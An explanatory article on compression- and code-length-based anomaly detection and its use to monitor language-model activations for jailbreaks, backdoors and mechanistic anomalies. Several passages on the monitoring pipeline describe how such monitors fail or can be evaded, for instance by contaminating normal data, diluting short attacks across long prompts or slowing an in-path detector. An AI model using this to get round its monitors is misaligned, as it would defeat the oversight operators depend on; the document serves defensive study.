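# Compression-based anomaly detection and its use for monitoring neural network activations

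## Code lengths, anomalies and activations

Compression-based anomaly detection finds unusual items by measuring their code length, the number of bits needed to describe them. A compressor fitted to normal data uses few bits for familiar items and many for unfamiliar ones, so code length can serve as an anomaly score. Data miners have used the idea for two decades on logs, transactions, graphs and network traffic. More recently, researchers have tried it on neural network activations, the numbers a network computes as it runs.

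Suppose a company runs a customer-service chatbot on a language model. As the model reads each request, a monitor copies some of its activations (the model's internal numbers) and calculates how many bits they take to encode, using a code fitted to last month's ordinary requests. Most requests need around 900 bits. One afternoon a request needs 1,500, far more than any ordinary request, so the monitor holds the reply and sends the request to a human reviewer, even though its wording matches nothing on a blocklist. These figures are invented, but *At the Edge of Understanding* (Suresh, Stanley and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar measurement on Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta. The paper uses a sparse autoencoder to represent the model's activations as combinations of entries in a large learned dictionary. Prompts that tricked the model into answering a forbidden request used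 more entries than prompts that failed to, and the paper treats a large number of entries as a sign that an input takes many bits to encode.

### Codes and probabilities

Suppose a source emits four symbols, A, B, C and D, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. A code that gives every symbol the same length needs two bits per symbol. Murray's lecture notes *Symbol codes* (2010) give a better code, in which A is 0, B is 10, C is 110 and D is 111. Its average length is 1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 2 + 1/8 × 3 + 1/8 × 3 = 1.75 bits. This is a prefix code, which means no codeword is the beginning of another, so a receiver needs no commas between codewords. For example, the string 0101100 can only mean ABCA. If B's codeword were shortened to 1, the code would lose this property, and 110 could mean either C or BBA.

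Short codewords are scarce, and the Kraft inequality states how scarce. If L(x) is the length of the codeword for x, every prefix code satisfies

Σ 2^(−L(x)) ≤ 1.

A one-bit codeword contributes 1/2 to the sum, and a two-bit codeword contributes 1/4. The four codewords above reach the limit exactly, since 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/8 = 1. Shortening D's codeword to two bits would raise the sum to 9/8, so no prefix code has those lengths. Galbrun (2022), in *The Minimum Description Length Principle for Pattern Mining*, explains that the converse also holds, so some prefix code exists for any set of lengths whose contributions total at most 1. Anomaly detectors depend on this limit, because a coder that uses most of the total on short codewords for normal items must give long codewords to anything else.

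The terms 2^(−L(x)) add up to at most 1, as probabilities do, so code lengths and probabilities can be converted into each other. The code length for an item x under a probability model P is L(x) = −log₂ P(x), which gives 1, 2, 3 and 3 bits in the example. If items really come from P, these lengths have the smallest possible average, and a code built for any other distribution needs more bits on average. Grünwald's *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* calls this the information inequality. Suppose the source starts emitting all four symbols equally often. The old code now averages 2.25 bits per symbol, up from 1.75, so someone watching only the bit count would notice the change. Half of the rise comes from the new source being less predictable, since even a code built for it would need 2 bits per symbol, and the other half comes from using the wrong model.

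Anomaly detection needs only the code lengths, so no bits have to be written out and the lengths can be fractions. For example, an item with probability 0.3 has a code length of 1.74 bits. An item with probability zero has an infinite code length, so a coder fitted to normal data has to reserve some probability for items absent from that data. For continuous quantities such as activations, a probability density replaces P(x), and the result is a code length at a fixed numerical precision.

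The code must also be fixed before the data arrive. Grünwald points out that once a sequence is known, anyone can design a code that encodes it as a single "1", however random it is. If the code is chosen beforehand, the chance of saving more than 20 bits on a record of fair coin tosses is below one in a million. This bound no longer holds if a monitor refits its coder on an item before scoring it.

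All these lengths depend on a choice of P. Kolmogorov complexity, K(x), largely removes that choice. It is the length of the shortest program that prints x and then halts. Galbrun compares a string that repeats the word "baobab" a thousand times, which a one-line loop can print, with an equally long string of the same three letters in random order, which the program has to contain in full. Changing the programming language changes K(x) by at most a constant that does not depend on x, though that constant can matter a great deal for short strings. No program can compute K(x) for every x, but the length of any program that prints x is an upper bound. A real compressor can therefore show that an item is simple, but never that it is complex. Randomness deficiency is the number of bits by which the shortest description of x is shorter than the code that the normal model assigns it.

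The minimum description length (MDL) principle, which goes back to work by Jorma Rissanen in 1978, replaces the universal programming language with a limited set of models whose code lengths one can calculate. In its two-part form it picks the hypothesis H that minimises L(H) + L(D|H), the bits for the hypothesis plus the bits for the data D given the hypothesis. Grünwald illustrates it with curve fitting. A polynomial of high enough degree passes through every point in a data set, so L(D|H) is tiny, but its coefficients take many bits to write down. A straight line takes few bits to describe but leaves large errors to encode. The total is smallest somewhere in between. In anomaly detection D is the normal data, and a new item x gets the score L(x|H). L(H) is the same for every new item, so it doesn't affect how they compare, but including it when choosing H penalises a coder that memorises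 its examples. However, L(H) depends on how one encodes hypotheses, and the simple two-part version offers no principled way to choose an encoding.

### What an activation is

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A transformer, the design behind most current language models, turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes it through a stack of blocks. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector, which each block updates, the token's residual stream. In each block, an attention layer and then a multilayer perceptron, a small feed-forward network, read from the stream and add their results back into it. Attention layers carry information from one token's stream to another's, so halfway up the stack the vector for a prompt's last token can reflect much of the preceding text.

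The activation at a given layer is the value of that vector after the block has finished, with one vector per token. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, and Suresh and colleagues read the nineteenth, where each vector holds 4,096 numbers. A 500-token prompt therefore yields about two million numbers at that layer. Some monitors use more than one layer. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026), for example, takes the vectors after each of several consecutive layers and examines how they change from one layer to the next.

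Monitoring a model's activations can be inexpensive because the model has to compute them anyway. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) note in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that checking every conversation with a second language model of similar ability could double the bill, while a small detector on the activations adds very little. Google DeepMind has deployed such detectors in user-facing versions of Gemini. They are probes, small classifiers trained on labelled examples of harmful and harmless requests, and they do not compute code lengths. Their deployment is good evidence that a large service can read activations as it runs, but not that code length is a useful score.

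### Four things a monitor might have to catch

An out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a different source than the data that defines normal. *AP-OOD* (2026) gives the example of a model trained to summarise news articles that receives a cooking recipe. The model may make serious errors on such inputs even when nobody intends harm. When Suresh and colleagues put a typo into 5% of the words in the questions of MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 66.7% to 51.0%. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) separates covariate shift, where the inputs change, from semantic shift, where the relation between inputs and correct labels changes. A code length can detect semantic shift only if the inputs change too, because the same inputs produce the same activations even when the correct labels have changed.

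An adversarial input is designed to make a model err or break its rules. A jailbreak is an adversarial input meant to get a language model to comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. Both are defined by intent, which need not leave a statistical trace. Kramár and colleagues chose cyberattacks as their test case partly because harmful requests in that field closely resemble legitimate questions from people defending their own systems.

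Attackers can also act earlier, during training, by planting a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when a trigger, such as a particular phrase, is present. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, classifies attacks on machine learning by the stage of a system's life at which they happen, and places backdoors in the training stage. According to Vassilev of NIST, poisoning about 0.001% of the training data can be enough to induce failures. The trigger can be an ordinary phrase, in which case the input looks normal and any sign of trouble has to come from what the model does with it.

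The remaining target is a mechanistic anomaly, in which the model reaches an answer by a different internal process from the one it uses on trusted data, though the answer may look fine. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes a hypothetical model that predicts what cameras will show in a vault containing a diamond. On trusted data the cameras show a diamond because it is there, but on a new input they might show one because someone has tampered with the sensors. The essay proposes finding the normal reason for the prediction and then testing whether it still applies, but calls this only "a vague hope".

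EleutherAI, a research group, built a test case by training language models to answer questions accurately when the prompt began with "Alice:" and by a fixed but unreliable rule when it began with "Bob:". Bob's rule often gives the right answer, so checking whether an answer is right doesn't reliably show which method the model used. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025) uses such models to look for a signal that an episode is abnormal, without assuming a particular trigger.

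The categories overlap. A triggered backdoor is usually also a mechanistic anomaly, and a jailbreak full of strange symbols is also OOD. But a method's success at detecting one category is little evidence that it will detect the others. For example, code length may be very high for a harmless recipe riddled with typos and ordinary for a dangerous jailbreak written in fluent prose.

### Training on normal data alone

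Code-length detectors usually rely on one-class training, in which the detector is fitted only to normal examples. This suits monitoring because new attacks may not resemble earlier ones, but it means that the meaning of a flag depends entirely on which examples are in the normal set. Suresh and colleagues tried a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around its training examples, on successful and unsuccessful jailbreaks of Llama 3.1 8B. Using only the count of extra dictionary entries, it correctly classified 67.4% of the successful jailbreaks and 68.0% of the unsuccessful ones.

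A score becomes a decision only with a threshold, above which the detector flags an item. The share of normal items above the threshold is the false-positive rate. In another experiment, the same group trained a small GPT-2 model on children's stories with no spelling mistakes, then scored clean stories and stories with a typo in 80% of the words. They set the threshold at various numbers of standard deviations above the mean score of normal text:

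| Threshold above the normal mean | Normal stories flagged | Misspelled stories caught |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 standard deviations | 29.7% | 100.0% |
| 1.0 | 14.8% | 100.0% |
| 1.5 | 6.7% | 100.0% |
| 2.0 | 2.3% | 99.8% |
| 2.5 | 0.9% | 98.2% |
| 3.0 | 0.2% | 88.6% |

This case is easy because four words in five are misspelled. With typos in only 20% of words, the scores of clean and misspelled text overlap much more. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) is the usual measure of how well the scores separate the two groups without picking a threshold. It equals the chance that the detector ranks a random anomaly above a random normal item, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The typo score had an AUROC of 0.999 at the 80% rate and 0.815 at the 20% rate.

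A detector with a high AUROC can still raise too many false alarms when traffic is heavy. If it ranks every anomaly above 99% of normal items but below the remaining 1%, its AUROC is 0.99, but any threshold low enough to catch an anomaly also flags that 1%. On a service with a million requests a day, that means 10,000 false alarms a day, and the rarer real attacks are, the smaller their share of the flags. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) notes that blocking too many conversations makes a service unusable.

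### The monitoring pipeline

Building a monitor involves choosing the normal data, fitting a coder, scoring new items, setting a threshold and acting on the flags, and each step can fail in a different way.

The normal data can be contaminated or too narrow. If last month's traffic already contained many uses of a working jailbreak, the coder will learn a short code for it, and the jailbreak will look normal. Data that is too narrow causes false alarms on harmless requests of kinds missing from the sample. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts failed to generalise to long ones. Those probes were trained on labelled examples, and there is no reason to expect a coder fitted only to short prompts, without labels, to do better.

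The main risk in fitting the coder is fitting the examples too closely or too loosely, which MDL addresses. A coder that memorises its examples gives long codes to new normal items. One that is too loose assigns so much probability to items that never occur that anomalies get codes hardly longer than those of normal items. Fitting also involves choosing a layer, which Suresh and colleagues recommend doing on held-out data. They expect middle to late layers to be the most informative.

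Activations come one per token, but the decision usually concerns a whole request, so the tokens' code lengths have to be combined into one score. Adding them up makes every long request look suspicious. Averaging them hides a short attack in a long document. If ten tokens out of 10,000 each need 300 extra bits, the average rises by 0.3 bits. Taking the highest-scoring token avoids this dilution, but a longer prompt has more chances to contain one odd token. Kramár and colleagues found dilution in probes that averaged over tokens, and got better results on long prompts with designs that take a maximum.

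A threshold set on the coder's training data will be too low, because the coder has already adapted to those items, and the false-positive rate in service will be higher than planned. Setting the threshold on separate normal data fixes this as long as the traffic stays the same, but the operator still can't use that data to estimate how many attacks will get through. Suresh and colleagues found that the best threshold varied with the type and strength of the shift, which an operator does not know in advance. Kramár and colleagues had attack examples to tune on, and they gave the most weight to false alarms on ordinary traffic when choosing their threshold.

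*Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) describes software that can run a detector in the path of generation or alongside it. In the path, the detector can stop a request before the next token. Alongside, it adds no delay but may raise the alarm only after the user has read the answer. If a detector in the path takes too long, the operator has to decide whether to let the request through or stop it. Letting it through gives an attacker a reason to slow the detector down, while stopping it means that a fault in the monitor can take the whole service offline. A flag can also lead to a second check instead of a refusal. Kramár and colleagues passed only the uncertain cases to a language model. The combination missed fewer attacks than the language model did alone, and used the language model for less than a tenth of requests.

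## When a long code signals an anomaly and when a short one does

Data-mining detectors that use compression mostly flag items with long codes. Algorithmic information theory, the study of shortest descriptions, seems to imply the opposite, because it defines an item as anomalous when it has a much shorter description than the normal model predicts. A single code length is not enough to decide whether to raise an alarm, so the detector needs to compare the item's code length under the normal model with the length of the shortest other description it can find.

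### A thousand bits

Suppose a normal source emits strings of 1,000 bits, and each bit is independently a one with probability 0.1. The code for this source uses −log₂ 0.1 = 3.32 bits for a one and −log₂ 0.9 = 0.152 bits for a zero. An average string has 100 ones and a code length of about 469 bits. The number of ones has a standard deviation of 9.5, and changing a zero to a one adds 3.17 bits, so the standard deviation of the code length is about 30 bits.

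A string with 200 scattered ones takes about 786 bits to encode, more than ten standard deviations above the average, so any detector that flags long codes will catch it. A string of 1,000 zeros takes only 152 bits, which is just as far below the average. The same detector ranks it as the most normal string. This is right in the sense that no other string is more probable, but its probability is 2^(−152), so the source will practically never emit it.

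A string with a one at every tenth place and zeros everywhere else has exactly 100 ones and a code length of 469 bits, which is exactly the average. No threshold on code length, high or low, can flag it, even though a one-line program can print it.

### Randomness deficiency

The periodic string is odd because it has a description far shorter than 469 bits. Randomness deficiency measures that gap. Ebtekar, Wang and Janzing (2025), in *Toward Universal Laws of Outlier Propagation*, write it as

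δ(x) = −log₂ P(x) − K(x | P*).

The first term is the code length of x under the normal model P. In the second, P* is the shortest program that computes P, and K(x | P*) is the length of the shortest program that prints x when given P* as input. For a string drawn from P, the two terms nearly cancel, because no description method can reliably give shorter descriptions than the code built for P.

The Kraft inequality makes this precise. The average of 2^δ(x) over strings from the normal source is

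Σ P(x) · 2^(−log₂ P(x) − K(x | P*)) = Σ 2^(−K(x | P*)) ≤ 1.

Statisticians call a score with this property an e-test. The property implies that, for any P, the normal source produces a deficiency of at least k bits with probability at most 2^(−k).

Randomness deficiency also dominates every other e-test that a program can approximate from below, meaning that for each such test λ, measured in bits, there is a constant c such that δ(x) ≥ λ(x) − c for every x. This holds because every e-test amounts to comparing P with some alternative distribution Q, with a score of log₂(Q(x)/P(x)). If Q is computable, a program can describe x by first describing Q and then using Q's code. The shortest program for x is therefore at most −log₂ Q(x) bits plus the bits needed to describe Q, up to a small constant. So a detector specialised for one kind of attack can outscore randomness deficiency by little more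 than the number of bits needed to specify that detector.

In practice, a real compressor has to approximate K. The compressed length is only an upper bound on K, so the resulting score is a lower bound on δ. A high score is therefore good evidence of an anomaly, but a low score may only mean that the compressor was too weak to find the pattern.

### How the two rules fit together

A simple description of any of the scattered strings, without the normal code, gives the number of ones and then the string's position in a list of all strings with that many ones. The number of ones takes about 10 bits to state because there are 1,001 possibilities. The table compares this description with the normal code. For the periodic string, it uses a short program in place of this description.

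| String | Normal code (bits) | Other description (bits) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 ones, scattered | 469 | 474 | −5 |
| 200 ones, scattered | 786 | 727 | 59 |
| All zeros | 152 | 10 | 142 |
| A one at every tenth place | 469 | a few dozen | over 400 |
| 900 ones, scattered | 3,005 | 474 | 2,531 |

The string with 200 ones is harder to compress than an ordinary string by any method, yet it has a positive deficiency. Ebtekar and colleagues use this kind of example to resolve the conflict. Going from 100 to 200 ones lengthens the normal code by 317 bits but the other description by only 253. For m bits with a fraction q of ones, they show that the deficiency is at least m · KL(q‖p), minus a term that grows only as log m. The relative entropy KL(q‖p) is the extra bits per symbol that a code built for a fraction p uses on data with a fraction q. It is positive whenever q differs from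 p, so the score detects both too many ones and too few. For 200 ones, m · KL(q‖p) is 64 bits before the logarithmic term is subtracted.

A long code therefore signals an anomaly only when some other model would have encoded the item in noticeably fewer bits, which is often but not always the case. Suppose one normal string in ten is a record of fair coin tosses and the rest come from the source above. A coin-toss string then costs about 1,003 bits, more than twice the usual figure, but no model encodes it in much less than 1,000, so its deficiency is about 3 bits. A detector with its threshold at 700 bits would raise a false alarm on a tenth of normal items. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that individually improbable items can be so numerous that one of them turns up often.

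If the normal source consists only of fair coin tosses, a long code can't reveal an anomaly. Every string of 1,000 tosses takes exactly 1,000 bits to encode under that source, so only a shorter description can identify one as anomalous. The same paper mentions a fault that makes every sensor output the same idle value. Each reading may be unremarkable on its own, but so many identical readings are a surprising coincidence, and a few bits describe them all.

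An experiment in the same paper shows that an ordinary compression algorithm, Lempel-Ziv, can sometimes find such coincidences. The experiment uses a chain of four numbers, each equal to the one before plus ten-digit random noise. Each run replaced the noise at one link with a single-digit number. The values before and after that link then shared almost all their digits, though neither looked strange alone. Lempel-Ziv therefore needed very few extra bits to encode the second value given the first. Choosing the link with the shortest such code found the fault in all 100 runs. The setting is artificial, and Lempel-Ziv is well suited to detecting this kind of fault.

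### Atypicality

Atypicality is a computable version of the same idea. Høst-Madsen, Sabeti and Walton (2017), in *Data Discovery and Anomaly Detection Using Atypicality*, call a sequence atypical if a universal coder, which adapts to the regularities in the sequence, encodes it in fewer bits than the best code for typical sequences. The condition is C_t(x) − C_a(x) > 0, where C_t is the code length under the typical code and C_a is the length under the universal coder.

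Both terms are necessary. With fair coin tosses as the normal source, C_t is the same for every string, so only C_a can reveal an anomaly. The last row of the table shows the opposite case. A source that emits 90% ones is exactly as compressible as one that emits 10% ones, so a universal coder needs 474 bits for either and cannot distinguish them. The normal code needs 3,005 bits for the string with 900 ones, which reveals the anomaly. According to Høst-Madsen and colleagues, detectors that compare only the compression rates of two data sets can miss such anomalies, because many completely different sources have the same entropy.

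The definition requires that a receiver could really decode the message, so C_a has to include some overhead. The sender must announce that an atypical sequence follows, state its length, and transmit the parameters of the alternative model. Without these charges almost any sequence would look atypical, since one could always pick a model to fit it after the fact. For strings of l independent bits, with a fraction q of ones where p is normal, the rule becomes

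l · KL(q‖p) > τ + (3/2) log₂ l.

Here τ is the number of bits needed for the announcement. The logarithmic term covers the bits needed to describe the unknown fraction of ones and the length of the string. For a 1,000-bit string, it comes to 15 bits. If one string in a thousand is atypical, τ is about 10 bits, leaving out a small constant, and the rule flags 1,000-bit strings with fewer than 50 ones or more than 160. The chance of a false alarm on a string from the normal source falls roughly as l^(−3/2) as the length l grows.

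This version catches the zeros and the 200 ones but misses the periodic string, because its only alternatives are other biased coins. In practice, a detector can only find the kinds of structure its second coder can express, so to catch the periodic string, C_a has to come from a coder that can exploit repetition, such as a general-purpose sequence compressor.

Høst-Madsen and colleagues do not treat flags on normal data as errors. They call a sequence such as a gambler's extraordinary run of luck "intrinsically atypical", and casino security would want to investigate it whether or not there was fraud. This makes sense for exploring a data set, but when a monitor screens requests to a busy service, sending a harmless one to a human reviewer wastes the reviewer's time, however unusual its statistics.

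### Image models that preferred foreign images

The best-known failures of raw code length come from image generators of 2018 and 2019. Newer designs have since replaced those models, but the failures are still instructive because their cause is much the same as with the string of zeros.

A generative model learns the distribution of its training images, and many can assign a likelihood to any image. Images from a different distribution should have low likelihoods and therefore long codes. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues tested this in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) using Glow, a model that converts images to random noise through a series of invertible steps. They trained it on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, then measured the likelihoods it assigned to images from SVHN, a collection of house numbers.

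A Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 photographs used 3.464 bits per dimension to encode new CIFAR-10 photographs, but only 2.389 to encode images of house numbers. A dimension is one colour value of one pixel, and each image has 3,072 of them, so the average house number's code was about 3,300 bits shorter than the average photograph's. A Glow model trained on pictures of clothing likewise gave handwritten digits much shorter codes than new pictures of clothing. Two other families of generative model, PixelCNN and variational autoencoders, showed the same pattern. However, a model trained on house numbers did not give photographs shorter codes than house numbers.

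Flagging images with long codes as anomalies does worse than guessing when a model trained on CIFAR-10 is tested on house numbers. *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues, 2019) reports an AUROC of 0.083 for this case and traces the problem to the simplicity of the house-number images. Single-colour images got the shortest codes and random noise the longest. Averaging the pixels of noise images over larger and larger blocks steadily shortened their codes. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between an image's likelihood and its size under an ordinary lossless compressor was −0.9 or stronger. Using PNG file size as the score gave an AUROC of 0.077 on house numbers, almost the same as the trained model.

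### Typical sets

One proposed remedy was to flag codes that are too short as well as too long. The typical set of a source contains the sequences whose code length per item is close to the source's entropy H, its average code length. For N items and a small tolerance ε, the condition is

|−(1/N) Σ log₂ P(xᵢ) − H| ≤ ε.

In the thousand-bit example, the entropy H is 0.469 bits per symbol. The all-zeros string, at 0.152 bits per symbol, and the string with 200 ones, at 0.786, both fall outside the typical set.

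Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) argued in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* that the image models behave like a high-dimensional Gaussian, whose density is highest at the centre even though almost all samples lie in a thin shell around it. If each of d dimensions has unit variance, the shell's radius is about √d, or 55 for an image with 3,072 dimensions. A point at the centre has a shorter code than any sample but almost never occurs. In line with this, a model trained on CIFAR-10 never generated anything like a house number, even though it gave house numbers a higher likelihood than CIFAR-10 images.

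The test averages the code lengths of a batch of images and measures how far the result is from the training average. It sets the threshold by measuring how much this average varies across many batches of normal images held out of training. For Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of batches of two house-number images, all batches of ten, and about 1% of normal batches.

The test failed whenever foreign and normal images had similar code lengths. With a Glow model trained on celebrity faces, the code lengths of CIFAR photographs peaked at nearly the same value as those of the faces, and no threshold could separate them. The same problem occurred with a PixelCNN trained on clothing and tested on images of letters, where the test flagged only 1% of the letters, even in batches of 25. Like the periodic string, these images are anomalies with an average code length, but they come from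 real data. The test's reliance on batches is also a problem for a monitor that has to judge one request at a time. The tokens of a prompt could serve as a batch, but they are far from independent.

### Subtracting a compressor's length

Serrà and colleagues proposed a different remedy, which is to subtract the length L(x) that an off-the-shelf lossless compressor needs for the same image:

S(x) = −log₂ P(x) − L(x).

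S(x) is the randomness deficiency with a practical compressor in place of the shortest program. Apart from a constant for the decompressor, L(x) is at least K(x), so S(x) tends to understate the deficiency. The paper derives S as a likelihood ratio between the trained model and a universal one. An image of a house number has a short code under the trained model, but the compressor's code for it is so much shorter than for photographs that S is high.

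The table gives AUROC figures for Glow trained on CIFAR-10, with FLIF as the compressor. The two-sided test flags individual images whose code length is far above or below the average.

| Foreign images | Code length alone | Two-sided test | Code length minus compressor's length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-colour images | 0.024 | 0.963 | 1.000 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.001 | 0.998 | 1.000 |
| House numbers | 0.083 | 0.845 | 0.950 |
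| Traffic signs | 0.609 | 0.689 | 0.931 |
| Celebrity faces | 0.621 | 0.458 | 0.863 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 0.582 | 0.576 | 0.736 |

The two-sided test corrects the worst failures but does worse than guessing on faces, whose code lengths are close to normal. Subtraction does better in every row. The last row is the hardest case because CIFAR-100 contains similar photographs from a different set of classes, some of which overlap with CIFAR-10. The score of 0.736 somewhat overstates the method's performance, because the comparison uses the model's own training images as the normal group, and unseen CIFAR-10 photographs already score 0.618 against them. With PixelCNN++ as the generative model, CIFAR-100 scored only 0.535.

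The choice of compressor can greatly affect detection. For house numbers, the AUROC was 0.787 with PNG and 0.974 with JPEG2000. For handwritten digits scored by a Glow model trained on clothing, it was 0.997 with FLIF and 0.493, no better than guessing, with JPEG2000. An operator without examples of the anomaly cannot know in advance which compressor will work well for detecting it.

Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, became popular only after these experiments, but they have the same underlying bias. Goodier and Campbell (2023), in *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, found that an image's complexity strongly affects the likelihood these models assign to it. They also corrected for complexity with a ratio, and got results comparable to those of the best methods based on generative models.

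Outside photography, generative models have recently done better. Bomatter and Gouk (2026), in *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments*, altered recordings of brain activity in controlled ways, such as by swapping channels or filtering out some frequencies. Scores from a generative model, including likelihood and typicality, detected the changes considerably better than scores from a classifier, which mostly missed them. However, both kinds of score helped predict when the clinical classifier would be wrong, since some errors come from ordinary recordings that are hard to classify.

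### Densities change with the coordinates

One might hope that a perfect model of the normal data would remove these problems. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, prove that for continuous data it would not. A density is an amount of probability per unit of volume, so it changes when a change of coordinates stretches or squeezes the space. If f is an invertible map, the density at the new point f(x) is

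p_new(f(x)) = p(x) / |det J(x)|,

where J(x) is the matrix of derivatives of f, and the absolute value of its determinant is the factor by which f expands volume near x. In terms of code length, the new coordinates add log₂ |det J(x)| bits. Multiplying every measurement by the same constant adds the same number of bits to every item, which does no harm. If the expansion varies from place to place, the ranking of items can change.

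For a standard Gaussian variable, the code for 2 is 2.9 bits longer than the code for 0. Replacing each value with its percentile loses no information, but it spreads normal data evenly, so every point has the same density and the difference disappears. Le Lan and Dinh show that a similar map exists in any number of dimensions under weak conditions. In the new coordinates, every item has the same code length, so neither a one-sided threshold nor a typicality test can flag anything. Other maps can produce almost any ranking, including the reverse of the original.

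Le Lan and Dinh argue from the principle that whether an item is anomalous should not depend on the coordinates used to describe it. A critic could reply that nobody picks coordinates at random, and that a sensible choice already reflects useful knowledge about which differences matter. Le Lan and Dinh accept that such knowledge is necessary, and ask detector designers to state it openly. Their argument applies directly to activation monitors because activations are continuous. Rescaling one part of an activation more than another, or passing it through a further layer, can change which requests look anomalous.

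Comparing two code lengths avoids much of the difficulty. Sabeti and Høst-Madsen (2017), in a follow-up also titled *Data Discovery and Anomaly Detection Using Atypicality*, extend atypicality to real-valued data. They note that a code length depends on the number of digits kept and on the scale of the data, but that the precision term cancels when comparing two codes for the same data. A general change of coordinates also cancels, because it adds the same log₂ |det J(x)| bits to both code lengths. This cancellation requires converting both models to the new coordinates. Running PNG again on transformed pixels instead gives a different code length, which changes the score.

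### Density in a network's own representation

Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025), in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, work out when a single code length is the best possible score. Neyman and Pearson showed that the ideal score is the ratio of the density of anomalies to the density of normal data. If anomalies are spread evenly over the space, their density is constant and ranking by code length is optimal. A detector that uses raw code length therefore implicitly assumes a second model, in which anomalies are uniform in the chosen coordinates. This assumption fails for photographs from a different dataset, because almost every point in pixel space is noise rather than a photograph.

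Järve and colleagues suspected that density would be more useful when measured on a network's internal representation than on pixels. They fitted a diffusion model to the activations of the last layer before the output in ResNet-18, an image classifier. With CIFAR-10 as the normal data, ranking images by likelihood gave an AUROC of 0.933 for house numbers, compared with 0.083 for Glow's pixel likelihoods. The two experiments used different density models, so the switch from pixels to activations may not explain the whole improvement. The diffusion model's AUROC averaged 0.873 on the foreign data sets closest to CIFAR-10, against 0.906 for the best of six established detectors. On more distant data sets, it averaged 0.917, against 0.935.

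The results were much worse on ImageNet-200, a larger collection with 200 classes. The diffusion model's likelihood scored 0.522 on similar foreign images and 0.638 on distant ones, while the best established detectors scored 0.837 and 0.939. A single Gaussian that treated each dimension separately scored 0.709 and 0.772, better than the diffusion model, although it had been far behind on CIFAR-10. Järve and colleagues suggest that their diffusion model was too small, or trained too briefly, to learn the density of 200 classes.

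## General-purpose compressors on sequences and streams

Many data-mining detectors use an existing compressor, such as the one that makes zip files, instead of training a probability model. They compare file sizes, so they can score any data that can be written as a sequence of symbols. But file size is a crude measure of code length, and later detectors read probabilities out of the compressor or compare two codes.

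### Counting the extra bytes

The basic detector compresses normal data, x, and records the compressed size, C(x). It then appends the test item, y, compresses the combined data and scores y by the increase in size, C(xy) − C(x). A compressor such as gzip replaces repeated text with short references to earlier copies, so an item that resembles the normal data adds few bytes. Ebtekar and colleagues used the same subtraction to find the faulty link in their chain of numbers.

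*Anomaly Sequences Detection from Logs Based on Compression* (Wang, Han and Fang, 2011) gives a small example with gzip. The normal data are four short sequences joined as 1234123512341235, which gzip compresses to 30 bytes. Appending 1234 adds no bytes, 1237 adds one and 32145 adds five. The compressed file is almost twice as long as the original 16 characters because gzip puts a header and a checksum in every file. This overhead cancels when one compressed size is subtracted from the other, but file sizes are rounded to whole bytes, so the score of a very short item can be off by several bits.

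### The compression-based dissimilarity measure

Keogh, Lonardi and colleagues (2007), in *Compression-based data mining of sequential data*, turn the byte counts into a ratio:

CDM(x, y) = C(xy) / (C(x) + C(y)).

The ratio is close to 1 when x and y have nothing in common, because compressing them together then saves nothing. It is about 0.5 for two identical files if the compressor detects the repetition. The ratio is less informative when the files differ greatly in size. If x compresses to 100,000 bytes and y to 200, even a perfect match only lowers it to 0.998.

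The algorithm finds an odd segment in a long series by cutting the series in half, keeping the half that is more dissimilar to the whole, and repeating. The program is twelve lines long. It assumes that there is only one anomaly, and in the early rounds a small anomaly can go undetected in a half that is mostly normal. A variant avoids both problems by dividing the series into windows and comparing each window with the rest. The user has to choose the window size, but on heartbeat recordings any size from a quarter of a heartbeat to four heartbeats gave the right answer.

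Keogh and colleagues tested the window variant on twenty benchmark series from the Aerospace Corporation and located every anomaly to within 25 data points. On three of these series, they could tune two rival methods, one of them a support vector machine, to find the anomaly in any one series, but the same settings then failed on the other two. In a heart recording of 21,600 points, the two highest-scoring segments matched premature beats that a cardiologist had marked. When used to identify which of four patients a recording came from, the measure had error rates of 6.25% and 7.5% on two signals, compared with 16.25% and 11.25% for dynamic time warping, which stretches series to align them.

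These tests show that the measure ranks segments well, but they give no false-positive rate. Every benchmark series contained an anomaly, and the halving search returns a location even when a series has no anomaly.

### Execution logs

Wang and colleagues used gzip only to explain the idea, and gave three reasons for not using it on real logs. Gzip looks for matches only in the most recent 32 kilobytes of data, so it ignores most of a large normal set. It works on bytes, while the natural unit of a log is a whole entry. It also finds spurious patterns across the joins between sequences, such as 34123 in the example above.

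Their detector instead builds a grammar, a set of rules that regenerates the normal sequences. From the sequences 1234, 1235, 1234 and 1237, it derives one rule for the shared part, 123, and builds its other rules from that one. The whole grammar takes 12 symbols. Adding 1239 takes two more symbols and adding 2238 takes four, so 2238 is more anomalous.

Wang and colleagues tested the grammar on a fault in the web server lighttpd. They trained it on 500 correct requests and tested it on 1,000 others, two of which had timed out. The log listed every line of code that the server ran, and the grammar reduced 3.3 million training entries to 2,793 symbols. The two faulty requests each added 41 symbols to the grammar, while no other request added more than three. In a similar test on the caching program memcached, the three faulty requests added 27 symbols each and the rest added at most one.

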